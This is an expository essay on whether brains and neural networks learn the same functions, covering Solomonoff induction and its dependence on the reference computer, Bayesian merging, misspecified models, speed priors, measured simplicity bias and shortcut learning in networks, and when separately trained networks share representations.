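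The same problem arises in ordinary function learning. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) considers functions from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers, with arithmetic that wraps round at 19. The examples show that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The obvious guess is f(x) = x, but x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 fits just as well, and it gives f(0) = 9. About 288 quintillion functions fit all three examples. Preferring functions from smaller families doesn't settle the choice between these two, because f(x) = x is one of 361 straight lines and the cubic is one of 361 functions made by adding a straight line to x³ − 4x². In a language with "x³ − 4x²" as a basic term, the cubic's family would be the natural one.

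Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any prior is a simplicity prior in some language, because one can always design a code that gives the shortest descriptions to whatever the prior favours. Premise 1 therefore has almost no content until someone specifies the language. To support the conclusion, it must mean that brains and networks favour functions that are simple in nearly the same language, which experiments would have to establish.

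Bushnaq expects the constant to be small for the computers that people usually consider. If it is 10,000 bits, it will be cancelled by a million examples worth 0.01 bits each, which is a small number of examples for a modern language model. The choice of language therefore probably makes little difference to a learner with that much data in common cases, and matters most in rare or unobserved ones. Sterkenburg adds that if two computers are fixed first, the difference between the complexities they assign to a sequence becomes negligible per bit as the sequence grows. But if the sequence is fixed first, someone can choose a pair of computers that makes the difference as large as they like.

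A single "natural" universal computer would solve the problem, but nobody has found one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls Müller's 2010 attempt remarkable but unsuccessful. Another proposal is to accept only computers that some reference computer can simulate with a short program, but someone still has to choose the reference computer.

Ebtekar and colleagues propose giving up on an absolute standard of simplicity and measuring a program's length from an "information vantage point", meaning everything the learner already has access to. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but for somebody who has memorised the play, the words "text of *Hamlet*" describe it completely. They prove that another predictor can do better than Solomonoff induction from this vantage point only to the extent that its code already contains information about the data. This is a good answer to which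 prior a given learner should use, but it helps less with the argument about brains and AI models, because a newborn child and a freshly initialised network have different vantage points and so different standards of simplicity.

An agent may never recover from a bad choice of universal computer, because its actions affect what it observes. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied AIXI, an idealised agent that combines Solomonoff induction with a reward to maximise. They showed that an unlucky or adversarial choice of universal computer can make AIXI misbehave drastically, and they point out that no invariance theorem is known for it. For example, if AIXI's prior makes it nearly certain that opening a door is fatal, it will never open the door, and so will never get the evidence that would correct the prior. People also choose much of what they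 observe, so even a long life may not correct a bad prior in the brain.

### When two Bayesians come to agree

Data can bring learners with different priors together even if neither prior is the right one. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two Bayesians who watch the same events will eventually agree, on one condition. Let P and Q be their probabilities, and suppose that Q gives some probability to every event to which P gives some probability. Then, with probability 1 according to P,

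the largest value of |P(E) − Q(E)|, over all events E, tends to 0 as both update on the same data

This is a very strong form of agreement, because the events include ones about the whole infinite future. The invariance theorem guarantees that if one Solomonoff prior gives an event positive probability, all the others do too. All Solomonoff priors therefore meet the condition, and learners with these priors merge regardless of which computers they use.

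The phrase "according to P" matters because a learner can be certain of an agreement that never comes. Suppose Pat is certain that a coin is fair, while Quinn thinks it equally likely to be fair or two-headed. Pat is sure that they will come to agree, because a tail will eventually turn up and Quinn will then drop the two-headed hypothesis. But if the coin is two-headed, Pat keeps giving heads a probability of one half, while Quinn becomes almost certain of heads. Quinn's probability that every later toss will be heads rises towards 1 while Pat's stays at 0, so more shared evidence pushes them towards the greatest possible disagreement. Quinn gave this outcome a probability of one half from the start. Neth cites a general result by Nielsen and Stewart that a learner for whom the condition fails must give some probability to this kind of polarisation.

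*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that the condition is essentially necessary as well as sufficient. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem concerns what a Bayesian believes will happen, which may be wrong, as *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) points out. That paper proves a version that does not depend on anyone's beliefs. It describes a strategy for betting against two forecasters that will discredit at least one of them unless their predictions converge. This is probably the best mathematical support for the idea that successful predictors become alike, though it concerns only their predictions, and both forecasters have to face the same sequence of events.

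Sterkenburg notes, however, that for any two ideal learners with Solomonoff priors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. This gap is small because the learners' own priors give such sequences a total probability of zero, but it is much larger for learners that can exist.

No real computer can calculate Solomonoff's prior, because that would require knowing which programs eventually print something and which run forever without output. Any real learner has to be computable, and an argument by Hilary Putnam shows that every computable predictor gives zero probability to some computable infinite sequence. Each bit of this sequence is the opposite of the one the predictor rates more likely, given the bits so far. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never learns it. It gives each bit a probability of at most one half, so the probability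 of the whole sequence is zero.

Neth argues from this that Solomonoff priors face a dilemma, because two defences of them conflict. One is that the choice of universal computer doesn't matter in the long run, since all Solomonoff priors eventually merge. The other is that the prior can be uncomputable and still be useful, since it has computable approximations. But two computable approximations may rule out different sequences, in which case the Blackwell–Dubins condition fails and they may disagree forever.

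The sequences in Putnam's proof are contrived, since producing one means running the learner's own calculations and then doing the opposite of what it predicts. An opponent in a game might do that, but falling objects do not. Neth's argument therefore removes a guarantee of agreement without making disagreement likely. Sterkenburg's more damaging criticism is that, for any computable prediction method, one can choose a universal computer and a resource limit that make the method count as an approximation to Solomonoff induction. The claim that brains and neural networks both approximate it therefore does not alone imply that they resemble each other.

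Bushnaq gives a more practical guarantee for a learner that considers only programs within fixed limits on time and memory. If one of those programs predicts the data fairly well, the learner's total prediction error exceeds that program's by no more than the program's length in bits. Switching to another universal computer adds the length of a translator program to this bound and requires somewhat more time and memory. Two limited learners will therefore both predict nearly as well as the best program within the limits, but they can make different mistakes even if their scores are equal.

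### When no available hypothesis is true

Errors are guaranteed to keep shrinking only if the true source, or something equivalent to it, is among the learner's hypotheses. If it isn't, the data determine the best approximation, which can be different for different data.

Suppose the true function is y = x², and two learners can represent only straight lines. Each finds the line with the smallest average squared error, but one sees inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the other sees inputs spread evenly from 0 to 2. The best line passes through the average of the data, and its slope is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x. On the range from 0 to 1, both are 1/12, so the slope is 1. On the range from 0 to 2, the covariance is 2/3 and the variance is 1/3, so the slope is 2.

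| Inputs seen | Best line | Prediction at x = 1 (truth: 1) | Prediction at x = 2 (truth: 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | x − 1/6 | 0.83 | 1.83 |
| 0 to 2 | 2x − 2/3 | 1.33 | 3.33 |

More data from the same ranges will not bring the two lines closer together. Both learners have the same prior and unlimited data, and y = x² is the true function for both. They converge on different functions because they sample different ranges of x and neither can represent x². If they could also represent quadratic functions, both would find x² exactly, and the difference in their data would no longer matter. Greater capacity therefore makes convergence more plausible, but only to the extent that it lets the learners represent the true function, and nobody expects a brain or an AI model to represent the whole world exactly.

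Bayesian learners behave much the same way. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that, under suitable conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth. The closest hypotheses are those with the fewest extra bits per example, averaged over the data the learner receives.

When several hypotheses are equally close to the truth, chance can decide between them. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) discusses a learner that considers only two possibilities for a coin, 20 per cent heads or 80 per cent heads. If the coin is fair, both are equally wrong. Each head is 2 bits of evidence for the 80 per cent hypothesis, and each tail is 2 bits for the other. In 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 10, which gives 20 bits of evidence for one hypothesis. The learner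 will then favour that hypothesis by about a million to one, and a second learner given another 100 tosses of the same coin may be just as sure of the other.

In that example, neither hypothesis has a true advantage over the other, but their predictions differ, so chance, rather than the prior, determines which one gets more weight. The same paper reports a worse case that Grünwald and Langford found in 2007, with infinitely many hypotheses. In that case, the posterior keeps most of its weight on bad hypotheses forever, although the particular hypotheses keep changing.

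### Charging for running time

Solomonoff's prior ignores how long a program takes to run. A program that needs a trillion years to predict the next second counts as simple if it is short. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "speed prior" in 2002 to correct this. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, studied a variant that divides each program's weight by its running time t:

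weight of a program = 2^(−length) / t = 2^(−(length + log₂ t))

Each doubling of the running time costs as much as one extra bit of program. Here are two programs that make the same predictions:

| | Length | Steps | Solomonoff weight | Speed prior weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and slow | 100 bits | 2^60 | 2^(−100) | 2^(−160) |
| Long and fast | 130 bits | 2^20 | 2^(−130) | 2^(−150) |

At a billion steps per second, the short program takes about 37 years and the fast one about a millisecond. Solomonoff's prior gives the short program about a billion times as much weight as the fast one, while the speed prior gives the fast one about a thousand times as much weight as the short one. Filan and colleagues proved that programs much slower than the fastest ones that fit a sequence contribute a share of the speed prior's total weight that approaches zero as the sequence grows.

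A learner that favours fast programs still predicts well when the source takes little computation. Filan and colleagues showed that its number of errors grows only logarithmically with the length of the sequence if the source is deterministic and runs in polynomial time. Two such learners should therefore agree about regularities that take little computation to exploit. This supports the convergence argument, since much of what brains and AI models predict must require little enough computation for both to manage.

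For other regularities, the hypothesis that a simplicity prior favors depends on how much computation is available. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines the best model of some data as the program that minimizes the combined length of the program and the data compressed with it, among programs that finish within a time limit. The length of that program then measures how much structure can be found with that much computation, and the remaining bits count as noise. For an encrypted copy of a very repetitive file, the best model with unlimited time consists of the cipher, the key and a short description of the file. With an ordinary time limit, the best model treats the encrypted file as random bits. So even if a brain and an AI model have the same data and the same preference for short descriptions, they may learn different functions wherever one has the time or memory for a calculation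 that the other can't do.

### The ideal inductor that does not think like us

The differences between these kinds of learner help settle the dispute under *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* over whether a perfect Solomonoff inductor would think like a person. The objector who raised that case concluded that similar data, objectives and inference are not enough, and that someone would have to check that the internal representations match. Cannell answered that the inductor would recreate human brains. This answer assumed that the inductor computes a whole multiverse, so getting text out of it would amount to reading text that people had written in universes close to ours.

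That picture is plausible. The laws of physics may well be short, so a short program for a person's experiences might consist of those laws, a starting state, and the person's location in the universe. But as the objector replied, the inductor's hypotheses would then also describe everything else in full detail. People use only rough concepts of one another, such as moods and intentions.

Whether the inductor "shares" our internal model depends partly on the measure. A simulation that includes a person's brain contains the activity of every neuron in that brain. Linear regression, which ignores any extra activity in the model, could therefore predict recordings from the brain as well as the noise ceiling allows. A measure that compares the whole arrangement of the inductor's states with the brain's would probably show little similarity, because nearly all of the simulation represents other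 things. Cannell's reply is correct if sharing a model only requires that the brain's activity can be predicted from the simulation, but the objection is correct if it requires the two to be similar overall. The second meaning is the relevant one for whether people could follow how such a system thinks.

The objection is weaker against real AI models than against the ideal inductor. The inductor can simulate a brain particle by particle because it has no limit on running time. A model with limited compute can't, so it needs shortcuts, as people do. This makes it more plausible that its concepts somewhat resemble ours, but many shortcuts may be available, and equal predictions don't show which ones a learner has found.

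*Natural Latents* (2025) gives a condition under which models that make identical predictions also have translatable concepts. Suppose Alice's and Bob's models make identical predictions about two observable things, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Alice can be sure that her variable translates into Bob's terms if it accounts for everything that links the two observables, and if either observable alone is enough to work out its value. The bias of a coin comes close to meeting this condition for two long series of tosses. Once the bias is known, neither series gives any further information about the other, and each series is enough to estimate the bias. Bob's model must therefore contain the bias in some form, even if it describes the coin by its shape and how its metal is distributed. If a variable fails the condition, identical predictions do not guarantee that it translates.

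## Whether trained neural networks favour simple functions

Premise 1 is that successful learners favour simple functions. Experiments largely support this for neural networks. A network with random weights is far more likely to compute a simple function than any particular complicated one, and training mostly preserves this bias. But what counts as simple depends partly on the network's architecture, and the simplest function that fits the data is sometimes a shortcut that people would reject.

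### From weights to functions

An architecture defines a map from parameters to functions. Each setting of the weights gives one function, and many settings can give the same one. A single unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, is small enough to count by hand. Each input is 0 or 1, and the unit outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c is above zero and 0 otherwise. Suppose that w₁ and w₂ can each be −1, 0 or 1, and that c can be −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5. That makes 36 settings for 16 possible functions:

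| Function | Settings that compute it |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 12 |
| Always 1 | 12 |
| Each of 12 others, such as "both inputs are 1" | 1 |
| XOR (exactly one input is 1), and its opposite | 0 |

A random setting gives a constant function two times in three, although only 2 of the 16 functions are constant. Many changes to the weights leave a constant function unchanged, whereas the unit computes "both inputs are 1" only if all three numbers are right. A function that is easy to describe in English can still be hard or impossible to build in a particular network. XOR, for example, takes only a few words to state, but this unit can't compute it.

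For a larger network, P(f) is the probability that random weights compute the function f. Researchers draw the weights from the distribution they would use to start training, so P(f) serves as the network's prior. Theory and experiment suggest an upper limit on it:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f, and the constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the limit.

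This is because probable functions have short codes. Given a description of the network, about 20 more bits are enough to specify a function with probability 2^(−20), so that function can't be much more complex than the network's own description. The strict theorem assumes a finite number of weight settings, and it doesn't imply that every simple function is probable. XOR, for example, is simple but improbable for the single unit.

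No program can calculate K(f) in general, so researchers estimate it with Lempel–Ziv compression, the basis of zip files. They list the function's outputs for all inputs in a fixed order, as a string of 0s and 1s, and count the patterns that the compressor adds to its dictionary as it reads the string. As *Model selection in hybrid quantum neural networks* (2026) explains, a very repetitive string needs only a few patterns. The estimate misses other kinds of simplicity, such as that of the binary digits of π, which a short program can print but a zip program can't compress.

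### Weakening the bias on purpose

Early studies of this bias couldn't show that it was why networks generalise (do well on new inputs), because nobody could change its strength very much. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, changed it more by varying the size of the random starting weights in networks of tanh units. The output of a tanh unit follows an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and 1. Networks that start with small weights are "ordered", which means that similar inputs stay similar as they pass through the layers. Networks that start with large weights are "chaotic", which means that small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and they have a weaker bias towards simple functions.

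The main experiments used functions with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs and 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) such functions. The network had ten layers of 40 units, enough to compute any of these functions. Mingard and colleagues measured its prior by drawing random weights 100 million times, with the standard deviation of the weights set to several values from 1 (ordered) to 8 (chaotic). They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 18 quintillion functions fit any 64 examples, so a learner that picks one of them at random gets half of the other 64 right on average.

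When the target function was simple, the ordered networks generalised well and the chaotic ones did much worse, although both had fitted the training examples perfectly. The ordered networks most often learned a function simpler than the target, while the chaotic ones typically learned a more complex one. Both kinds did badly on very complex targets, so a simplicity bias helps only if the functions to be learned are simple.

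The chaotic networks still had a strong bias by ordinary standards. Their simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. This wasn't enough because the number of functions grows as 2^K. If each function's probability is proportional to 2^(−αK), all the functions of complexity K together have a probability proportional to

2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1 − α)K)

If α is 1, the two effects cancel, and a random network is as likely to compute a function of one complexity as of any other. If α is 0.8, all the functions of complexity 100 together are about 65,000 times as probable as all those of complexity 20. The measured prior of the ordered network was close to the case where α is 1.

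A second result makes it less likely that large starting weights disrupt training in some other way. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. For example, a function wrong on one input in ten fits 64 examples about once in 850 tries. Mingard and colleagues combined this probability with the measured prior to predict the complexity of the functions that training would find. The predictions closely matched the results of training from 1,000 random starts, for both ordered and chaotic networks.

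Networks that started with larger weights also generalised worse on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. Replacing a quarter or half of the digits' training labels with wrong ones made the target more complex, and networks with a stronger bias towards simple functions then had less of an advantage.

### The same preference in a different order

Networks with very different designs have similar priors in one respect. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, ranked functions from most to least probable and found that probability is roughly proportional to 1/rank. This pattern, called Zipf's law, also describes word frequencies. It held for fully connected networks, convolutional networks (which apply the same small filters all over an image) and transformers (the design behind most language models), except among the few most probable functions.

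If there are about 2^K functions of complexity up to K, a function of complexity K has a rank of about 2^K. Its probability is about 2^(−K), or 1/rank, which is why the law holds. Mingard showed that Solomonoff's prior also approximately follows the law.

He also proved that an ideal Bayesian learner with a flatter prior keeps making errors however large the problem grows. For example, if probability falls only as 1/√rank and the learner sees the correct labels for half of all inputs, his formula implies that it will get at least 29 per cent of the other half wrong, even with the best possible ranking of functions for the task. A prior steeper than Zipf's law makes the learner underfit many targets. This is a reason to expect successful learners to share the same overall strength of preference, whatever they are made of.

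Networks that favour simple functions need not favour the same ones. Mingard found that fully connected networks, convolutional networks and a deeper convolutional design called ResNet ranked functions differently on the same images. He also described a prior that follows Zipf's law but ignores all structure in the inputs, which would make it useless for learning. The networks differ in the same way as the universal computers U and V, which both favour short programs, although which rule is short depends on the computer. Two networks, or a network and a brain, could therefore have equally strong simplicity priors and learn different functions from the same data.

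A simplified network in the thesis shows that what counts as simple can depend on the architecture. The network's weights can take only a few values, and its prior favours functions that can be written briefly as a list of alternatives joined by "or", each made of conditions joined by "and". For seven inputs, the rule "at least one input is 1" needs seven alternatives with one condition each. Parity, the rule "an odd number of inputs are 1", needs 64 alternatives with seven conditions each. The two rules are about equally long in English, but this network can learn only the first easily.

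### Number sequences and flight delays

Other experiments suggest that the preferences of different networks still have a lot in common. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measured the probability that GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, gave to sequences of numbers. They generated the sequences with formulas that combined the number 2 and the position i through addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For instance, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability GPT-3 gave to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it, and the largest version of GPT-3 preferred simple sequences more strongly than much smaller versions did.

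GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text, where simple sequences are common. Goldblum and colleagues therefore generated sequences of ten binary digits from GPT-2 networks with random weights. Sequences that repeat a short block were exponentially more common than ones without repetition, and pretrained GPT-2 models favoured them even more strongly. So the bias exists before training and grows with training on structured data.

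They also took tables of data on airline delays, advertisement clicks and other subjects, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained a small convolutional network on the images. Such networks suit photographs, in which neighbouring pixels are related, but the arrangement of pixels in these images was arbitrary. The network still predicted well on new rows, and a mathematical bound based on how far the trained network could be compressed guaranteed most of that accuracy.

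These results make it less likely that simplicity depends entirely on architecture. They are weaker evidence about functions on which architectures differ, because a repeated block is simple in almost any description language, whereas parity is simple in some and complex in others.

### How close deep learning comes to Solomonoff induction

A prior that falls roughly as 2^(−K) resembles Solomonoff's, and *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* presents the resemblance as a rough explanation of why deep learning works. Bushnaq later turned part of that explanation into a proof. The argument has four steps:

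1. Give every setting of the weights within some large range the same prior probability, and update on the data by Bayes' rule.
2. Pick any setting w* that predicts well. Find the share of all settings that give nearly the same predictions as w* on every possible input, to within ε bits.
3. Define the cost of w* as C = −log₂(that share). A function that many settings compute has a low cost.
4. The learner predicts with an average over all settings, and at least that share of the average comes from near-copies of w*. This limits its loss over N examples:

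total loss ≤ total loss of w* + C + N × ε

Suppose one in every 2^1,000 settings nearly matches w*, with ε = 0.001. Over 100,000 examples, the learner then loses at most 1,000 + 100 = 1,100 bits more than w* does, or 0.011 bits per example. Solomonoff's bound has the same form, with a program's length in place of C.

The proof doesn't show that functions with short programs have a low value of C, which the comparison with Solomonoff induction needs. Bushnaq states this missing step as two conjectures. The first is that a learner using programs, with enough time and memory, can predict about as well as one using networks, with some extra error that depends on the number of bits needed to describe the architecture. He expects something like this to be true, because a computer can simulate a network. The second is that a learner using networks can predict about as well as one using programs,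 with some extra error from having to build a computer out of weights. He thinks this is false for many architectures, because his definition of a network is broad enough to include families of polynomials, which can't act as general computers.

The second conjecture might hold for transformers that write out intermediate steps, since these can imitate a computer with limited time and memory. Bushnaq tried to prove it but had difficulty ensuring that unused weights would not disturb the calculation, whatever their values. In his attempts, each bit of program kept requiring more than one bit of C. The overhead then grows with the length of the program, unlike a fixed translation overhead. If each bit of program required 1.2 bits of C, a 1,000-bit program would need 200 extra bits and a million-bit program would need 200,000.

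Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved a connection by another route. He studied transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and store each weight with fixed precision. For these networks, the smallest total size of weights that can compute a function f approaches

K(f) / log₂ K(f)

as K(f) grows, in suitable units. A function with a complexity of a million bits would need a total of about 50,000. Developers commonly use weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every training step, so this gives a reason for ordinary training to favour short programs. But the result concerns the best possible solution, and training may not find it. Musat's preliminary analysis also suggests that common priors over weights probably do not reproduce Solomonoff's full posterior.

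Sterkenburg sees little use in calling one kind of network's prior an approximation to "the" universal prior, since any computable predictor can count as an approximation to Solomonoff induction. The measured simplicity bias explains why networks generalise, but the link to Solomonoff induction doesn't show that a brain would have the same code.

### What gradient descent adds

The proof and the measured priors both describe a learner that takes all settings of the weights into account at once. Real training uses gradient descent, which starts from one random setting and adjusts it in small steps. It can miss a solution that is simple and common among the possible settings if no path of small improvements leads there.

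Parity is the standard example of a simple function that gradient descent struggles to learn. The target is 1 when an odd number of the inputs in some hidden group are 1. A guess that identifies all but one member of the group still agrees with the target on exactly half of all inputs, no more than a guess that gets every member wrong. Gradient descent therefore has almost nothing to guide it, although straightforward algebra can find the group from a modest number of examples. A participant in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* argues from such cases that what training can find matters even more than the prior.

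The prior still predicts a good deal for many ordinary tasks. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) compared gradient descent with random sampling, which draws random weights until a set of them labels every training image correctly. Earlier experiments had given conflicting results. Random sampling did worse than gradient descent with up to 32 training examples, but about as well or better in many tests with much more data.

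Drawing weights until one setting fits 600 images would take impossibly long. Pakman and colleagues instead used a method from physics that estimates how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. They applied it to small networks whose weights are all 1 or −1. These are the results for their basic network on handwritten digits, where guessing would score 10 per cent:

| Training images | Test accuracy, random sampling | Test accuracy, gradient descent | Gap in points |
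|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

With 600 training images, a typical setting of the weights that fits them, chosen without gradient descent, gets three quarters of new digits right. The architecture's prior therefore accounts for much of the accuracy. Gradient descent still cuts the error rate from 25 to 11.5 per cent. Across three networks and two sets of images, the gap between the two error rates generally shrank with more data, but for a deeper network on digits it rose from 8.3 percentage points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600. It would be unsafe to extrapolate from these figures to a large model with continuous weights, and Pakman and colleagues do not do so.

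Gradient descent may add its own bias towards simplicity. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, found that networks learn simpler and more structured mappings faster, and explained this by how training on one example changes the output for others. Mingard's thesis reports that high learning rates, which make each training step larger, can make the effective prior steeper than Zipf's law. Mingard and colleagues suspect that biases of this kind, beyond the simplicity bias of random weights, account for much of the recent progress in large language models.

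The main source of the bias matters for the comparison with brains. A bias that comes from having many redundant parameters should appear in almost any large network, including a biological one, but one that comes from gradient descent would carry over only if the way the brain changes its connections has similar effects.

### From yes-or-no inputs to photographs

The most detailed evidence comes from functions with a few yes-or-no inputs, and it isn't obvious that it carries over to images or sound. Photographs vary continuously, and a slight change in brightness should not change the label, so a sensible measure of complexity has to account for how close inputs are to each other. A Lempel–Ziv count on a list of outputs does not do this directly.

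Defenders of the Boolean experiments reply that different measures of simplicity usually agree about which objects are simple, so a bias that appears under several of them will probably appear under the right one. That is reasonable when all the measures apply to the same object, but turning a continuous function into a list of 0s and 1s creates a new object and may discard the distances that matter.

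Mingard and colleagues partly answered this objection with experiments on images. They measured complexity by estimating how densely the boundaries between labels are packed, which takes distance into account, and found the same pattern as in the Boolean experiments. But this shows a preference for functions with few boundaries, which is closer to a preference for smooth functions than for short programs. Preferring smooth functions helps a learner fill the gaps between its examples, but gives it no particular advantage on inputs far from them, where a short program might keep working perfectly.

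Copying a binary number is a good test of whether a network favours simple functions, because the program is very short: each output digit equals the matching input digit. A fully connected network that learns this task from odd numbers only will not reliably copy even ones, because the last digit of every training example was 1 and nothing in the architecture links the rule for that digit to the rule for the others. A person would probably see one rule for all the digits. Goldblum and colleagues point out a similar limit in transformers, which do a bounded amount of calculation for each input and so can't carry out many short algorithms that repeat a step as often as necessary.

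Premise 1 therefore holds for neural networks if "simple" means easy to build from the parts of a given architecture, within the number of steps that architecture allows. As with different universal computers, this should be enough for agreement on many familiar inputs, but not necessarily on inputs outside the training distribution.

### When the simplest rule is a shortcut

Even on familiar inputs, a preference for simplicity can lead a network to a rule that people would call wrong. A network trained to tell water birds from land birds may use water in the background to classify them, because most of its training photographs of water birds contain some. If it does, it will mislabel a duck photographed on a lawn.

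Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain such shortcuts by total description length. The bits needed to state a rule are a fixed cost, while the bits needed to record what it fails to predict grow with the number of examples. Suppose that three rules for the birds have these costs:

| Rule | Bits to state it | Extra bits per example | Shortest description |
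|---|---|---|---|
| Look for water in the background | 100 | 0.5 | Below 2,250 examples |
| Look at the bird's body | 1,000 | 0.1 | From 2,250 to 90,000 examples |
| Look at the body and work out where the photograph was taken | 10,000 | 0 | Above 90,000 examples |

As the amount of data grows, the learner first switches from the shortcut to the rule that people use, and then to a rule that also uses the location. Knowing the location improves predictions on the training photographs because some places have far more water birds than others, but it can mislead the learner at a place it has never seen.

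Marty and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to classify handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable clue. Small watermarks identified each image's source, but a network had to memorise many patterns to use them. As the amount of training data grew, the networks switched between these features in the order the theory predicts for the best possible compressor.

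This is a problem for the idea that enough data will make a model compute the same function as a brain. In the bird example, a person and a model could have the same simplicity prior and see photographs from the same places, but still learn different rules because the model had seen a hundred times as many. Increasing the variety of the data helps more reliably than increasing the quantity, because a shortcut that fails in many of the training environments requires more bits per example.

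The best-known shortcut in vision is texture. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people and image networks pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People nearly always labelled this picture "cat", while the standard networks of the time usually labelled it "elephant". When the researchers trained one of these networks on pictures with altered textures, it relied much more on shape, so the preference was not a fixed property of the architecture. By 2023, the largest vision models, trained on far more images, classified such pictures by shape most of the time. The original result is therefore poor evidence about the models of 2025 and 2026, though the label "cat" doesn't show that a model recognises the shape in the same way as a person.

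## Whether separately trained networks end up alike

If a simplicity prior and enough data leave only one function to learn, two networks that start from different random weights should learn the same function, and perhaps similar representations. Researchers can test this much more easily on AI models than on brains, because they can record every unit, repeat the training and change one condition at a time. If separately trained networks stayed very different, it would be surprising for any of them to match a brain.

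### When data determine the hidden variables

A model's internal variables are identifiable if the data determine them, up to a stated class of transformations. For example, if they are identifiable up to rotation, any two models that fit the data perfectly have the same internal activity once one is rotated to match the other.

Without labels or further assumptions, the variables of a nonlinear model are generally not identifiable. Suppose that photographs of a valley vary only in the height of the sun and the thickness of the fog, which follow the same bell curve independently of each other, and that a network generates the photographs from these two numbers. If each pair of numbers is plotted as a point, the points form a round scatter. If each point is then rotated about the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre, the overall distribution is unchanged, because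 every point keeps its distance from the centre.

A second network could take the stirred numbers as its variables, undo the stirring, and then do what the first network does. Both networks would generate the same photographs with the same probabilities, but each variable in the second would mix sun and fog in a complicated way. No number of photographs could favour either network, though a simplicity prior might favour the first, because undoing the stirring takes extra steps. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in 1999 that such alternatives always exist for independent variables without further assumptions.

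Classifiers and language models have much less freedom, because of how they produce their outputs. The last layer turns an input x into a list of M numbers, f(x). The model also has a list g(y) for each possible label or next word y, and it calculates

p(y | x) ∝ exp( f(x) · g(y) )

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Comparing y with a fixed reference label y₀ gives

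log [ p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x) ] = f(x) · ( g(y) − g(y₀) )

If another network with lists f′ and g′ gives the same probabilities for every input, the left-hand side is the same for both networks, so the right-hand sides are equal. Each label gives one linear equation connecting f(x) with f′(x). With M labels whose differences from y₀ point in independent directions, the equations have the solution f(x) = A f′(x), where the table A is the same for every input. The condition on the labels is easy to meet. GPT-2, for instance, chooses among about 50,000 words and pieces of words, far more than the number of entries in its lists. Some contrastive learners, which learn by telling matching pairs from mismatched ones, have the same form, so the result also covers them.

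If two of these models compute exactly the same function, their representations are therefore the same up to a linear map, at least in the last layer. Nobody has a comparable theorem for the earlier layers.

### Nearly equal predictions

Separately trained networks never give exactly equal probabilities. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that nearly equal probabilities do not guarantee similar representations. A confident classifier might give "cat" a probability of 99.99 per cent and divide the rest among "dog", "truck" and "ship" according to how close their lists are to the list for "cat". Rearranging the other labels changes how the last 0.01 per cent is divided. This hardly affects the predictions but can change the representation completely.

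In a simulation, they built two classifiers with different arrangements and made both more confident by lengthening the label lists:

| Length of each label's list | Difference in predictions | Similarity of representations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra loss from predicting one classifier's outputs with the other's probabilities. The similarity is a correlation that would be 1 if a linear map connected the representations. In the bottom row, the predictions differ by about 0.00014 bits per example. If one of these classifiers were correct but a learner's prior favoured the other by 100 bits, the learner would need about 700,000 examples to switch to the correct one.

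Nielsen and colleagues saw similar rearrangements in real training, using networks that sorted small photographs into ten classes and whose last layer represented each photograph with only two numbers. In one run, the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another they lay between the cars and the horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the similarity of their representations was only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem, because two dimensions leave little room for ten classes and the networks' predictions were not nearly equal (their divergence was about 1.1). In other experiments, wider networks learned more similar representations.

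A stricter kind of agreement guarantees similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues defined a distance that compares the logarithms of the probabilities two learners assign to each label, so it counts disagreements about very unlikely labels. If this distance is at most ε and each representation is a list of M numbers, the dissimilarity of the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε. For a list of 1,000 numbers, this limit rules nothing out unless ε is below 0.0005. Two learners may therefore need to agree very closely, even about very unlikely labels, before their representations have to match.

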